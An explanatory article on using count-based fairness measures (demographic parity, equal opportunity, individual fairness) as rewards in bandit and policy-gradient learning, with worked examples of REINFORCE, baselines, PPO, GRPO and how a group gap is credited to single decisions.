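# Using Non-Differentiable Fairness Measures as Rewards in Bandit and Reinforcement Learning

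## What does it mean to treat a fairness measure as a reward?

Banks, employers and courts use classifiers, which are programs that sort people into categories such as "approve" and "refuse". A fairness measure is a number, computed from a classifier's decisions, that expresses how differently the classifier treats groups or individuals. Most fairness measures are based on counts. For example, a researcher might calculate the difference between the shares of men and women a bank approved. Counts are easy to explain but awkward to train with, because the usual training methods rely on derivatives, and the derivative of a count is zero nearly everywhere.

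One way around this difficulty is to treat the measure as a reward. The designer lets the model make decisions, computes the fairness measure from them, and feeds the result back as a score that the model learns to raise. Learning from such scores is called reinforcement learning (RL). The learning algorithm needs the reward's value but not its slope, so the fairness measure does not have to be differentiable. Hu and Rangwala (2020) give this as the advantage of the approach in *Metric-Free Individual Fairness with Cooperative Contextual Bandits*.

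### Scores, thresholds and definitions of fairness

Most classifiers compute a score before making a decision. A loan applicant's score R might run from 0 to 1, where a higher score means a better chance of repayment. The bank picks a threshold t and approves everyone whose score exceeds it. Ŷ is 1 if the bank approves the applicant and 0 if it refuses. Y is 1 if the applicant would repay the loan and 0 if they would default. G is the applicant's group, a or b.

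Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Better Fairness-Utility Trade-off*, put the number of fairness metrics in the literature at over 70. The simplest is the **demographic parity gap**, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions:

|Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) − Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = b)|

This formula does not include the true label Y, which leads to two objections in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016). First, a bank could bring the gap to zero by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the percentages matched. Second, a perfect predictor can have a nonzero gap. If 60% of group a and 40% of group b would repay, a bank that approved exactly the people who would repay would have a gap of 0.2.

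Their alternative compares only the applicants who deserve approval. The **equal opportunity gap** is the difference between the groups' true positive rates:

|Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = a, Y = 1) − Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = b, Y = 1)|

A perfect predictor always has an equal opportunity gap of zero. **Equalised odds** is a stricter condition, which adds the same requirement for people who would default, so that false positive rates match as well:

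Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = a, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = b, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Equalised odds is a pair of equations, which must be reduced to a single number to serve as a reward. Zhang and colleagues use the average odds difference, which is the mean of the difference in false positive rates and the difference in true positive rates. Each difference can be positive or negative, so the two can cancel. If group b's false positive rate is 0.2 higher than group a's and its true positive rate is 0.2 lower, the average odds difference is zero, although the classifier violates both equations. A learner that uses this measure as its fairness reward could therefore converge on such a classifier.

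**Individual fairness** compares people instead of groups. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from a randomised classifier M, which gives each person a probability of each outcome, and from a distance d(x, y) that expresses how different two people are for the purpose at hand. They require, for every pair of people x and y:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here D is a distance between the two sets of probabilities. With only two outcomes, one common choice of D is the difference in approval probability. So if two applicants are 0.1 apart and the bank approves the first with probability 0.7, it must approve the second with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8. A hard threshold badly violates this condition, since it can give applicants with scores of 0.54 and 0.56 approval probabilities of 0 and 1. In practice, the hard part is obtaining the distance d. Dwork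 and colleagues call justifying its availability one of the most challenging aspects of their framework, and suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply it.

A bank can trivially satisfy all of these criteria by refusing everybody, since it then has no gap of any kind and treats similar people identically. A useful reward therefore has to include some measure of accuracy as well as fairness.

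### Why a counted gap has no useful derivative

Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, showed that many fairness goals can be written in terms of one quantity, the classifier's approval rate on a set of people. Demographic parity compares this rate between the two groups, and equal opportunity compares it between the members of each group with Y = 1. Each rate is an average of indicator functions, which equal 1 for an approved person and 0 for a refused one. An indicator is flat except at the threshold, where it jumps.

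Suppose group A has four applicants with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and group B has four with scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. At a threshold of 0.55, the bank approves two people in A and one in B, so the demographic parity gap is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Moving the threshold to 0.56 or 0.53 changes no decisions, so the gap stays at 0.25. At 0.49, the bank also approves the applicant in B with a score of 0.5, and the gap drops straight to 0.

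| Threshold | Approval rate in A | Approval rate in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 to just under 0.80 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 to just under 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.50 to just under 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.40 to just under 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.30 to just under 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Training usually changes the scores rather than the threshold, but the result is the same. With the threshold at 0.55, raising the score of B's third applicant from 0.50 to 0.54 doesn't change the gap, while raising it to 0.56 closes the gap. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each of a model's parameters in proportion to the derivative of the quantity being minimized. Here the derivative is zero, so the parameters don't change, even though slightly different values would close the gap.

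The equal opportunity gap also changes in steps, but larger ones. Suppose the two highest scorers in each group are the ones who would repay. At a threshold of 0.55, the bank approves both of A's repayers and one of B's, so the gap is 0.5. At 0.49, the gap is 0. This jump is twice as large as the one in the demographic parity gap because each rate averages over two people instead of four. More data makes the steps smaller. With 10,000 applicants in each group, one changed decision moves the demographic parity gap by 0.0001, but the gap is still flat between changes.

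Accuracy has this defect too, since it is also a count. Ordinary training avoids it by minimising a smooth loss, usually cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives the true label a low probability. Fairness researchers have tried the same approach. *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* (2023), for example, lists a sigmoid curve as one replacement for the jump. Such replacements, called smooth penalties or surrogates, are the main alternative to fairness rewards.

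People call both jumps and kinks "non-differentiable", but they are different. The absolute value |x| has a slope of −1 to the left of zero and +1 to the right, so it has a kink at zero, the only point where it has no slope. Suppose the bank compared average scores instead of approvals. If group A's average is 0.5 and group B's is 0.4, the gap is |0.5 − 0.4| = 0.1, and raising every score in B by 0.01 reduces it to 0.09. The formula has a kink where the averages are equal, but everywhere else the slope shows which way to change the scores to reduce the gap.

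Kinks, points where a function is continuous but not differentiable, rarely cause problems in training. In *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026) add a final layer to a neural network that moves its predictions to the nearest ones within a fairness limit. They prove that the layer is differentiable almost everywhere, and argue that an optimiser working on random batches of data has zero probability of landing exactly on a point where it isn't. Their limits apply to average predictions. They also write demographic parity in terms of the number of approvals, using a cut-off of 0.5, but the indicator function that counts approvals breaks the differentiability their layer depends on.

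A measure can be differentiable almost everywhere, however, and still provide no useful gradient. The counted gap in the example has a derivative at every threshold except the eight scores, but that derivative is always zero.

### Classification as a contextual bandit

To use the counted gap as a reward, a researcher has to describe classification as a problem of choosing actions, usually a contextual bandit. In each round, the learner receives a case, picks one action, and sees the reward for that action. The action does not affect later cases. The learner's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each case.

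For a loan classifier, the parts line up as follows:

- The context is what the bank knows about the applicant.
- The action is the predicted label, approve or refuse.
- The reward is a term for correctness combined with a term for fairness.

The first two lines and the correctness term predate their use in fairness. *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation* (2018) describes the conversion as a standard procedure, and *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (2026) uses it with a reward of 1 for the correct label and 0 otherwise. Both papers study how to estimate a policy's value from limited feedback. They use the conversion for testing because a dataset with known labels lets the experimenter check the estimate against the true value.

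Fairness enters through the second term of the reward. Hu and Rangwala use

reward = (1 if the prediction is correct, otherwise 0) − λ × (a measure of unfairness)

where λ, the fairness weight, sets how much unfairness counts against accuracy. Zhang and colleagues instead use λ × fairness + (1 − λ) × utility, where utility covers accuracy and similar measures of performance. The same symbol does different work in the two formulas. Setting λ = 1 in the first leaves the reward for correct predictions at full strength, and in the second it removes that reward altogether, so a value of λ means nothing without its formula. Demographic parity brings a further complication, because the gap belongs to many decisions together while a bandit receives a reward for each one.

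In supervised learning, the usual way to train a classifier, the algorithm has the true label of every training case, so it can work out how every possible answer would have scored. A bandit learner finds out only how the answer it gave scored. Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification*, give the example of an image classifier with more than 10,000 possible labels. A human rater sees the image and the predicted label and replies only "right" or "wrong". If the reply is "wrong", the learner can rule out that label but still knows little about the rest.

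How much the learner is hurt by not seeing the correct label depends on the number of labels. With two labels it loses nothing, since knowing that one is wrong identifies the other as right. With K labels and T rounds, Erez and colleagues prove that when the learner chooses from a large class of rules, the number of extra mistakes it makes compared with the best rule in the class grows in the worst case like √(KT), compared with √T when it sees the correct labels (both up to logarithmic factors). For 28 labels, that is a factor of about five. For small classes of rules, they found an algorithm that removes K from the part of the bound that grows with T, but a neural network can represent far too many rules to benefit.

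The case for hiding labels that are in the dataset rests on the fairness term. A dataset records whether an applicant repaid, but not which decision would have been fair. When fairness is measured as a gap between groups, no such label could exist, because the fair decision for one applicant depends on what happens to everyone else. A reward can include that gap without a correct answer for each case. *Balancing the Scales* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2024) makes the related point that in RL generally, the learner receives a reward for the action it chose, whether or not that action was the correct one.

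In full reinforcement learning, actions can affect later cases. In chess, for example, a move changes every position that follows, so the learner has to credit early moves for late results. Hu and Rangwala note that a contextual bandit's actions, unlike a full RL agent's, do not influence its environment, so the bandit can learn from the current reward alone. Earlier work had treated a run of training examples as one long sequence of linked decisions, but examples in a shuffled dataset do not depend on one another. Eshuijs and colleagues therefore chose the bandit, and adapted two standard RL algorithms to it by making every episode one step long.

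The bandit description fits a fixed dataset better than actual bank lending. A refusal today may affect an applicant's finances and therefore their application next year, and the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

### What there is to find out, and the data

Policy-gradient methods can train on a fairness measure used as a reward, because the expected reward of a randomised policy changes smoothly with the policy's probabilities even where the reward itself jumps. It is less obvious whether anyone should train this way, since smooth penalties fit into ordinary training and keep the full information in the labels. The main questions are therefore what a fairness reward gains over a smooth penalty and how much it reduces accuracy, since a classifier can always shrink the fairness gap by making worse predictions.

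Most of the evidence comes from a few public datasets. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 558 articles on fairness from 2014 to mid-2021. The three most used datasets were Adult (118 articles), COMPAS (81) and German Credit (35).

- **Adult** contains 48,842 people from a US census survey of 1994, and the task, as *Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) describes it, is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.
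- **COMPAS** takes its name from a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, covers defendants whom the tool scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 (the description is from *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*, 2021), and asks whether police arrested them again within two years.
- **German Credit**, often just "German", holds records of bank customers and asks whether each is a good or a bad credit risk.
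- **BiasBios** consists of 393,423 short biographies with a gender label, and the classifier has to pick the right profession out of 28.

The first three datasets are a poor basis for general conclusions. Fabris and colleagues doubt that they suit general-purpose testing, citing contrived prediction tasks, noisy data, severe coding mistakes and the datasets' age. Papers also clean the data differently. For example, one widely used version of Adult keeps only 45,222 of the people, so two results on Adult may come from different data. The worst problem is in German Credit, whose documentation shows that a customer's sex can't be reliably recovered from the file. Many papers, including recent ones, have still used it to measure gaps between men and women.

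## How can a learner improve a reward that has no derivative?

The usual method is to have the model output a probability of approval and draw each decision at random with that probability, instead of comparing a score with a threshold. Each decision is still either an approval or a refusal, but the expected reward (the average over many draws) changes smoothly with the probability. If approving an applicant earns the bank 1 and refusing earns 0, raising the probability from 0.50 to 0.54 raises the expected reward by 0.04.

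The expected reward therefore has a slope even where the reward has none, and the learner has to estimate that slope from the decisions it makes. The standard tool is the score-function estimator, which several groups derived in the 1960s, according to *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019). Williams (1992) developed it for reinforcement learning under the name REINFORCE in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*.

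### From expected reward to a sampled estimate

Let π(a|x) be the probability that the policy gives to action a in case x, and R(a) the reward for that action. The policy has parameters θ, and ∇ means the gradient with respect to θ, a list with one derivative per parameter. For a single case, the expected reward is a sum over the possible actions:

J(θ) = Σₐ π(a|x) R(a)

Changing θ changes how likely each action is but not what it earns, so R(a) behaves as a constant when we differentiate:

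∇J = Σₐ R(a) ∇π(a|x)

This gradient contains no derivative of R, so only the policy has to be differentiable. However, the sum requires the reward of every action, and a bandit learner sees only the reward of the action it takes. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the learner also can't estimate the sum by sampling, because it isn't an average over the policy's own actions.

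A fact about logarithms turns it into one. The gradient of log π is ∇π / π, so ∇π = π ∇log π. Substituting this gives

∇J = Σₐ π(a|x) R(a) ∇log π(a|x)

Each term now carries the probability of its action, which makes the sum an expected value. The learner can sample one action a from its policy, observe the reward, and compute

ĝ = R(a) ∇log π(a|x)

It then adds a small multiple of ĝ to θ. A single estimate may be far off, but the estimates average out to the true gradient.

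The factor ∇log π(a|x) is the direction that makes the sampled action more likely, and the reward sets how far to move. This factor equals ∇π/π, and dividing by π compensates for rarity. An action with probability 0.01 appears about once in a hundred samples, but its ∇π is multiplied by 100 when it does. The compensation works only if the samples come from the policy itself. In an example from *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Barke, 2026), a policy produces two correct answers with probabilities 0.01 and 0.04, and each earns a reward of 1. If a designer instead samples them with probabilities 0.10 and 0.02 without correcting for the change, the learner trains as though they earned 10 and 0.5.

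The reward can be anything the designer can evaluate, including a count or the output of a black-box program. The only conditions are on the policy, whose probabilities must change smoothly with θ and whose set of possible actions must not depend on θ. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* shows how the estimator fails when the second condition is broken. Suppose a policy draws a number uniformly between 0 and θ and earns that number. The expected reward is θ/2, so its slope is 1/2, but the estimator gives −1/2 because raising θ makes larger numbers possible and the existing samples contain none of them. A hard threshold is unsuitable for a related reason, since it gives every action a probability of 0 or 1. A sigmoid curve, the usual way to turn a score into a probability, avoids this problem because it never quite reaches 0 or 1.

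The derivation also assumed that θ affects the reward only through the choice of action. Some reward formulas include the policy's own probabilities, so changing θ also changes the reward for each action. The true gradient then has an extra term, the average of ∇R(a). REINFORCE omits this term because it treats the reward as a constant.

### A worked example

Suppose a policy approves an applicant with probability p = 0.3. It computes p from a score s with the sigmoid p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so s is about −0.85. The reward is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, so the expected reward is p. The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), so the exact gradient of the expected reward with respect to s is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

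The sampled estimate multiplies the reward by the gradient of the log-probability. Williams worked out that this gradient is y − p for this kind of policy, where y is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. If the policy approves, the estimate is 1 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.7. If it refuses, the estimate is 0 × (0 − 0.3) = 0. Approval happens 30% of the time, so the mean is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which matches the exact gradient. Neither estimate is close to that mean, and the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 0.3 × 0.7² − 0.21², or about 0.103.

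Cross-entropy training uses nearly the same formula. It moves the score in proportion to Y − p, where Y is the true label. REINFORCE replaces the label with the policy's random decision and multiplies the difference by the reward.

### Terms that do not depend on the action

The probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1, and this has a useful consequence:

Σₐ π(a|x) ∇log π(a|x) = Σₐ ∇π(a|x) = ∇ Σₐ π(a|x) = ∇1 = 0

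Making one action more likely must make others less likely, and the changes cancel when weighted by probability. In the example, 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × (−0.3) = 0.

It follows that the designer can subtract any number b from the reward without changing the average estimate, as long as b doesn't depend on the sampled action:

E[(R(a) − b) ∇log π(a|x)] = ∇J − b × 0 = ∇J

Such a number is called a baseline. It can differ from case to case and change during training. A good choice makes the estimates less noisy. With b = 0.3, the mean reward in the example, the estimate is (1 − 0.3) × 0.7 = 0.49 after an approval and (0 − 0.3) × (−0.3) = 0.09 after a refusal. The mean is still 0.21, but the variance falls to about 0.034, so the learner needs about a third as many samples for the same precision. It now also learns from refusals, which previously gave an estimate of zero.

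By the same algebra, a term in a fairness reward has no average effect on the policy if its value is the same whichever action the learner samples, because it then acts as a baseline. Suppose a bank subtracts 10 times last month's approval gap from the reward for every decision. If the gap was 0.25, each reward falls by 2.5. Today's decision can't change last month's gap, so approval and refusal lose the same amount, and the average update is the same as it would be without the penalty. Raising the fairness weight from 10 to 100 would add noise without changing the average update.

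| Amount subtracted from the reward | Estimate after approval | Estimate after refusal | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.103 |
| 0.3 (mean reward) | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.034 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 2.5 (last month's gap × 10) | −1.05 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.680 |

Williams noted that the mean reward is not the best baseline. In this example, a baseline of 0.7 removes the variance entirely. But finding that value requires knowing the rewards of both actions, and a learner that knew both could compute the gradient exactly without sampling. Williams described the variance-minimising baseline as harder to estimate, and cited simulations in which learning was only slightly faster with it than with the mean.

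Baselines also affect which policy the learner ends up with. Suppose approval earns 1 and refusal earns 0.5, with no baseline. Both rewards are positive, so each update makes the sampled action more likely. The average update still favours approval, but an early run of refusals can push the probability of approval close to zero, after which the learner almost never tries it again. Williams compared this to a biased random walk that can finish at the wrong end. Any baseline between 0.5 and 1 prevents this, because refusal then earns less than the baseline and sampling either action makes approval more likely.

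Williams had no general proof that the method converges, even with a baseline, and found it "generally very slow even when it succeeds". Noise is a particular concern for fairness measures because a reward that depends on many decisions is affected by the randomness in all of them.

### What later methods add

Most recent work on policy gradients concerns large language models. The reward there is often a 1 or 0 from a program that checks the model's answer, so, like an approval count, it has no derivative. Shen and colleagues trace the methods used with such rewards, from REINFORCE to the latest variants, back to the same expected-reward objective. The later methods mostly add ways to deal with noise and with updates that go too far.

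**A learned critic** is a second model that predicts the policy's average reward V(x) for each applicant x. The learner multiplies ∇log π by the advantage, R(a) − V(x), which is positive when an action did better than usual for that applicant. In long tasks, the learner also uses the critic's predictions in place of rewards that haven't arrived yet, so the critic's errors can bias the gradient. A contextual bandit has no later rewards, so Eshuijs and colleagues could train their critic simply to minimise (V(x) − r)², where r is the observed reward. In this setting, a poor critic makes the gradient estimates noisier but doesn't bias them.

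**Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)** lets the learner use each batch of samples more than once. Plain REINFORCE has to discard a batch after one update, because the samples came from a policy that no longer exists. PPO multiplies the advantage A by the ratio ρ between an action's new and old probabilities, and maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

"Clip" replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest value inside it, and ε is typically 0.2. Suppose the old policy approved an applicant with probability 0.3. If approval turned out better than expected, the sample pushes the probability up until it reaches 0.36, then stops. If approval turned out worse than expected, the sample pushes the probability down until it reaches 0.24. Other samples can still move the probability past these values.

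Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on seven simulated robotics tasks. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it, though the second average is below zero because of one task with a very negative score.

**Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)** does away with the critic, which for a language model has to be about as large as the model itself. The model answers the same prompt several times, and each answer's advantage is

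(its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so correct answers get an advantage of 1.73 and wrong ones get −0.58. The group mean is almost a true baseline, except that it includes the answer's own reward. For a group of eight, this multiplies the average gradient by 7/8 but doesn't change its direction. The RLOO variant avoids this by averaging only the other answers' rewards.

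The division by the standard deviation matters more, because it gives extra weight to prompts on which the answers nearly all agree. A correct answer has an advantage of 2.65 when it is the only correct one in eight, but 1 when four are correct. Dai, Dai and colleagues (2025) modified GRPO in *EQPO* to reduce gaps in diagnostic accuracy between patient groups. They argue that in clinical data, the prompts given extra weight tend to be easy cases from the majority. If all the answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Dai and colleagues point out that this happens with the minority cases on which the model always fails.

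A classifier with two actions would run into this often. If it approves an applicant with probability 0.99, eight samples will all be approvals 92% of the time.

In *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?*, Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) removed parts of GRPO to see which mattered. They trained small language models on 1,800 school mathematics problems, with rewards that were never negative. On five English mathematics tests, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 32.8% before training, 37.3% after GRPO, and 38.3% after GRPO without clipping. When they also removed the comparison within the group and trained on raw rewards, the model averaged 30.9%, below its score before training. Training on raw rewards did improve a smaller model, from 19.8% to 22.6%, but that model reached 26.5% with the group comparison.

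Clipping guards against the problems caused by reusing old samples, so it has little effect in the simplified method, which draws its answers from the current policy. The result on clipping is therefore consistent with the robotics experiment. Someone training a small classifier with a fairness reward could reasonably start with REINFORCE and a baseline, and add clipping only if they want to reuse batches.

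**An entropy bonus** keeps the policy from settling too early. Entropy measures how random the policy's choices are. For two actions, it is highest, at 0.69, when each has probability 0.5, and it falls to 0.06 when one has probability 0.99. A learner gets no information about actions it never samples, so designers often add a small multiple of the entropy to the objective. Adding it to the reward as a plain number would not work, because the policy's entropy in a given case is the same whichever action the learner samples, and it would cancel like any other baseline.

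The size of the entropy bonus needs some tuning. Verma (2026), in the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*, describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30 of training and exploded in later versions. In fairness experiments, a strong bonus can also confound the results because it pulls everyone's approval probability towards 0.5, which narrows the expected demographic parity gap even without a fairness reward. A valid comparison would therefore use the same bonus with and without the fairness reward.

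### Predicting the reward instead

Value-based methods instead learn to predict the reward of each action and then choose the action with the highest prediction. The predictor has to be differentiable, or at least easy to fit, but the reward doesn't need a derivative because it is only the number being predicted. Eshuijs and colleagues tested two of these methods.

A **Deep Q-Network (DQN)** is a neural network that predicts a reward Q(x, a) for each action. In the bandit version, training minimises (r − Q(x, a))² on past decisions. The learner usually picks the action with the highest prediction, but occasionally picks one at random to keep learning about the others.

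**LinUCB** assumes that each action's expected reward is a weighted sum of the case's features, and fits the weights by a form of linear regression. It explores by adding a bonus for uncertainty, choosing the action with the highest value of

θ̂ₐᵀx + α √(xᵀ Aₐ⁻¹ x)

The first part is the predicted reward. In the second part, the matrix Aₐ summarises the cases in which the learner has already tried action a, so the square root, which measures uncertainty, is larger for unfamiliar kinds of case. The number α sets the weight of this uncertainty. Suppose the predicted rewards are 0.6 for approval and 0.5 for refusal, with uncertainties of 0.05 and 0.3. If α is 1, the totals are 0.65 and 0.8, and the learner refuses in order to find out more.

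A fairness term that doesn't depend on the action is as useless in a value-based method as in REINFORCE, since it shifts all predictions equally and leaves their order unchanged. The main difference is that a value-based method ends with a fixed choice for each case, apart from exploration, while a policy gradient produces probabilities. Hu and Rangwala chose a policy gradient because their fairness measure compares two sets of probabilities.

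Those probabilities are a drawback if the bank doesn't want to decide loans by lottery. It might train a randomised policy and then approve everyone whose probability exceeds 0.5, but the training would not have optimised that rule. If the approval probability is 0.51 for everyone in group A and 0.49 for everyone in group B, the expected gap in approval rates under random decisions is 0.02. With the cut-off, the bank approves all of A and none of B, so the gap is 1.

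## How does a gap between groups become a reward for single decisions?

If a bank approves two of four applicants in group A and one of four in group B, the demographic parity gap is 0.25. That gap is defined only between the groups, but a policy-gradient learner needs a reward for every decision, so the designer has to choose how to spread the 0.25 over the eight decisions.

The designer can measure the gap on a batch of decisions and give every decision in the batch the same reward, or work out how much each decision adds to the gap and reward it accordingly. A shared reward works with any fairness measure but makes learning very noisy. Per-decision credit is much more precise, but the designer has to know how the measure depends on each decision. The two methods can also favour different policies, because the gap measured on a batch depends partly on chance.

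### One reward for the whole batch

Suppose a batch contains n_A applicants from group A and n_B from group B. Let D be the measured gap, the share of A that the policy approved minus the share of B. Every decision in the batch then receives

R = −λ|D|

and the learner computes

ĝ = R × Σᵢ ∇log π(ŷᵢ|xᵢ)

where ŷᵢ is 1 if the policy approved applicant i and 0 if it refused. This is REINFORCE with the whole batch treated as one large action. The policy draws each decision independently, so the probability of the batch is the product of the individual probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum.

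Every decision in a batch gets the same reward, but that reward still depends on each decision, because each approval in A raises D by 1/n_A. A penalty for last month's gap would cancel out, since current decisions can't affect that gap. If A is ahead, batches with more approvals in A tend to get a lower reward, and the learner learns from this difference over many batches.

Only the fairness part of the reward has to be shared across decisions. Whether a prediction is correct doesn't depend on what happens to the other applicants, so the designer can add a separate accuracy term to the reward for each decision.

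A shared reward is appealing because it requires only the value of the measure. The designer could therefore use the ratio of two approval rates, the largest gap among twenty groups, or the output of an auditor's program that nobody outside the audit firm can inspect.

### Credit for each decision

Per-decision credit starts from the approval probabilities. Let p̄_A and p̄_B be the average probabilities in the two groups, so that the expected gap is Δ = p̄_A − p̄_B. If A is ahead, the gradient of the penalty −λ|Δ| is

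−λ(∇p̄_A − ∇p̄_B)

Each average splits into one term per applicant, and the log-derivative identity turns each term into something the learner can sample. The estimate becomes

ĝ = Σᵢ cᵢ ŷᵢ ∇log π(ŷᵢ|xᵢ), where cᵢ = −λ/n_A in group A and +λ/n_B in group B

When A has the higher approval rate, each approval in A receives a reward of −λ/n_A, each approval in B receives +λ/n_B, and refusals receive zero. If B's rate is higher, the signs swap. In a batch with 90 people from A and 10 from B, an approval in A receives −λ/90 and one in B receives +λ/10. The reward in B is nine times as large in magnitude because one approval changes B's approval rate nine times as much.

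A squared penalty, −λΔ², multiplies these rewards by 2|Δ|, so they shrink as the gap closes. With an absolute-value penalty, the rewards stay at full size until the other group moves ahead and then change sign, which can make the gap swing back and forth around zero.

In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) used per-decision credit to train policies for decisions such as bail and lending. They defined each group's "benefit" as the average of some function of the decision and the true label, and penalised the squared difference between the two groups' benefits. If the function is just the decision, the difference is the demographic parity gap. They estimated the gradient of each group's benefit separately, and noted that the result resembles REINFORCE with one-step episodes. On COMPAS, with a large enough fairness weight, the trained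 policy reached perfect demographic parity but lost utility (the benefit of correct releases minus the cost of making them).

Their formulas need correcting before reuse. The penalty has a plus sign, which would reward a larger gap. The printed gradient also omits the factor for the gap's size and direction. Without that factor, the learner would keep pushing the same group down even after that group had fallen behind.

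Their version of equal opportunity has a different problem because it averages the decision times the label over the whole group, which gives the true positive rate multiplied by the share of the group that would repay. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay, and the bank approves 80% of the repayers in each. The equal opportunity gap is zero, but the benefit is 0.48 for group A and 0.32 for group B. A learner that closed this difference would create a gap in true positive rates. The remedy is to credit only approvals of people who would repay, and to divide by the number of those people in the group instead of by the group's size.

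Some measures, such as precision (the share of approved applicants who repay), also have a denominator that depends on the policy. Changing a decision can change both the number of approved repayers and the number of approvals, so the designer needs the quotient rule. If a bank approves 40 people in a group and 32 of them repay, precision is 0.8. The credit toward raising precision is then (1 − 0.8)/40 = 0.005 for approving a repayer and (0 − 0.8)/40 = −0.02 for approving a defaulter. *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) applies the same rule to problems with many linked decisions and builds the result into the advantage that a standard PPO learner uses.

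### How much noisier the shared reward is

Suppose the policy approves each applicant in A with probability 0.7 and each applicant in B with probability 0.3, with 50 people in each group. The true gap is 0.4, and A has the higher approval rate in practically every batch, so both methods estimate the same gradient. The table shows the update to one A applicant's score, assuming the policy turns scores into probabilities with a sigmoid.

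| Method | Mean update | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward, no baseline | −0.0042λ | 0.184λ |
| Shared reward, average reward as baseline | −0.0042λ | 0.042λ |
| Per-decision credit | −0.0042λ | 0.0027λ |

Even with a baseline, the shared reward has a standard deviation ten times its mean. The applicant's own decision moves the gap by 0.02, while random variation in the other 99 decisions typically moves it by about 0.09. The learner would need roughly 230 times as many batches to match the precision of per-decision credit.

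In a real model, parameters affect many applicants at once, but this reduces noise less than one might expect. For a parameter that raises every score in A equally, the shared estimate (with the baseline) has a standard deviation of about 1.7 times its mean. Per-decision credit reduces this to 0.09 times the mean.

Larger batches do not fix this. With 5,000 people per group instead of 50, the ratio for the shared reward is still about 1.7, because the measured gap is more precise but the reward has to be divided among a hundred times as many decisions. Splitting those people into 100 batches of 50 per group and averaging the results works better, because it cuts the noise by a factor of ten. Per-decision credit does get more precise as the batch grows.

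A better baseline removes most of the difference between the methods. An applicant's baseline may depend on everyone else's decisions, so the designer can subtract from each applicant's reward the reward the batch would have earned if the bank had refused that applicant. Refused applicants then get zero, and approved applicants get the change their approval made to the batch's reward. If A is clearly ahead, an approval in A widens the gap by 1/n_A and earns −λ/n_A, while an approval in B narrows it by 1/n_B and earns +λ/n_B. These are the same rewards as the chain rule gave. Unlike the chain rule, this method works when the measure is a black box, but the designer has to recompute the measure for every approval.

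Variance was already a concern in early work on classifiers. In *Fair classification via Monte Carlo policy gradient method*, Petrović, Nikolić and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier to optimise a group fairness measure and predictive performance directly, and proposed two techniques for reducing the variance of the gradient estimates. They report that their model achieved better trade-offs between accuracy and unfairness in a comparison with seven other models.

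Petrović and colleagues believed their algorithm was the first for fair classification to handle non-differentiable constraints with reinforcement learning (RL), and Zhang and colleagues also date the use of RL for fair classification to 2021. If related work counts, the date is earlier, because Kilbertus and colleagues applied a REINFORCE-like gradient to group gaps in 2019 and Hu and Rangwala rewarded individual fairness in 2020. The results of Zhang and colleagues are not a replication of Petrović and colleagues' work, since they based their training on a different framework, GetFair, whose policy adjusts a classifier's parameters instead of choosing its decisions.

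### The two rewards can favour different policies

The measured gap D varies from draw to draw, even for the same policy and the same applicants. The average of a squared quantity equals its squared average plus its variance, so

E[D²] = Δ² + Var(D)

For a fixed set of applicants, the variance is

Var(D) = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n_A² over group A, plus Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n_B² over group B

Crediting each decision separately, in the direction set by the true expected gap Δ, reduces only Δ². Giving every decision the same reward of −λD², where D is the observed gap, reduces the sum of Δ² and the variance of D, so it also penalises the policy for deciding at random.

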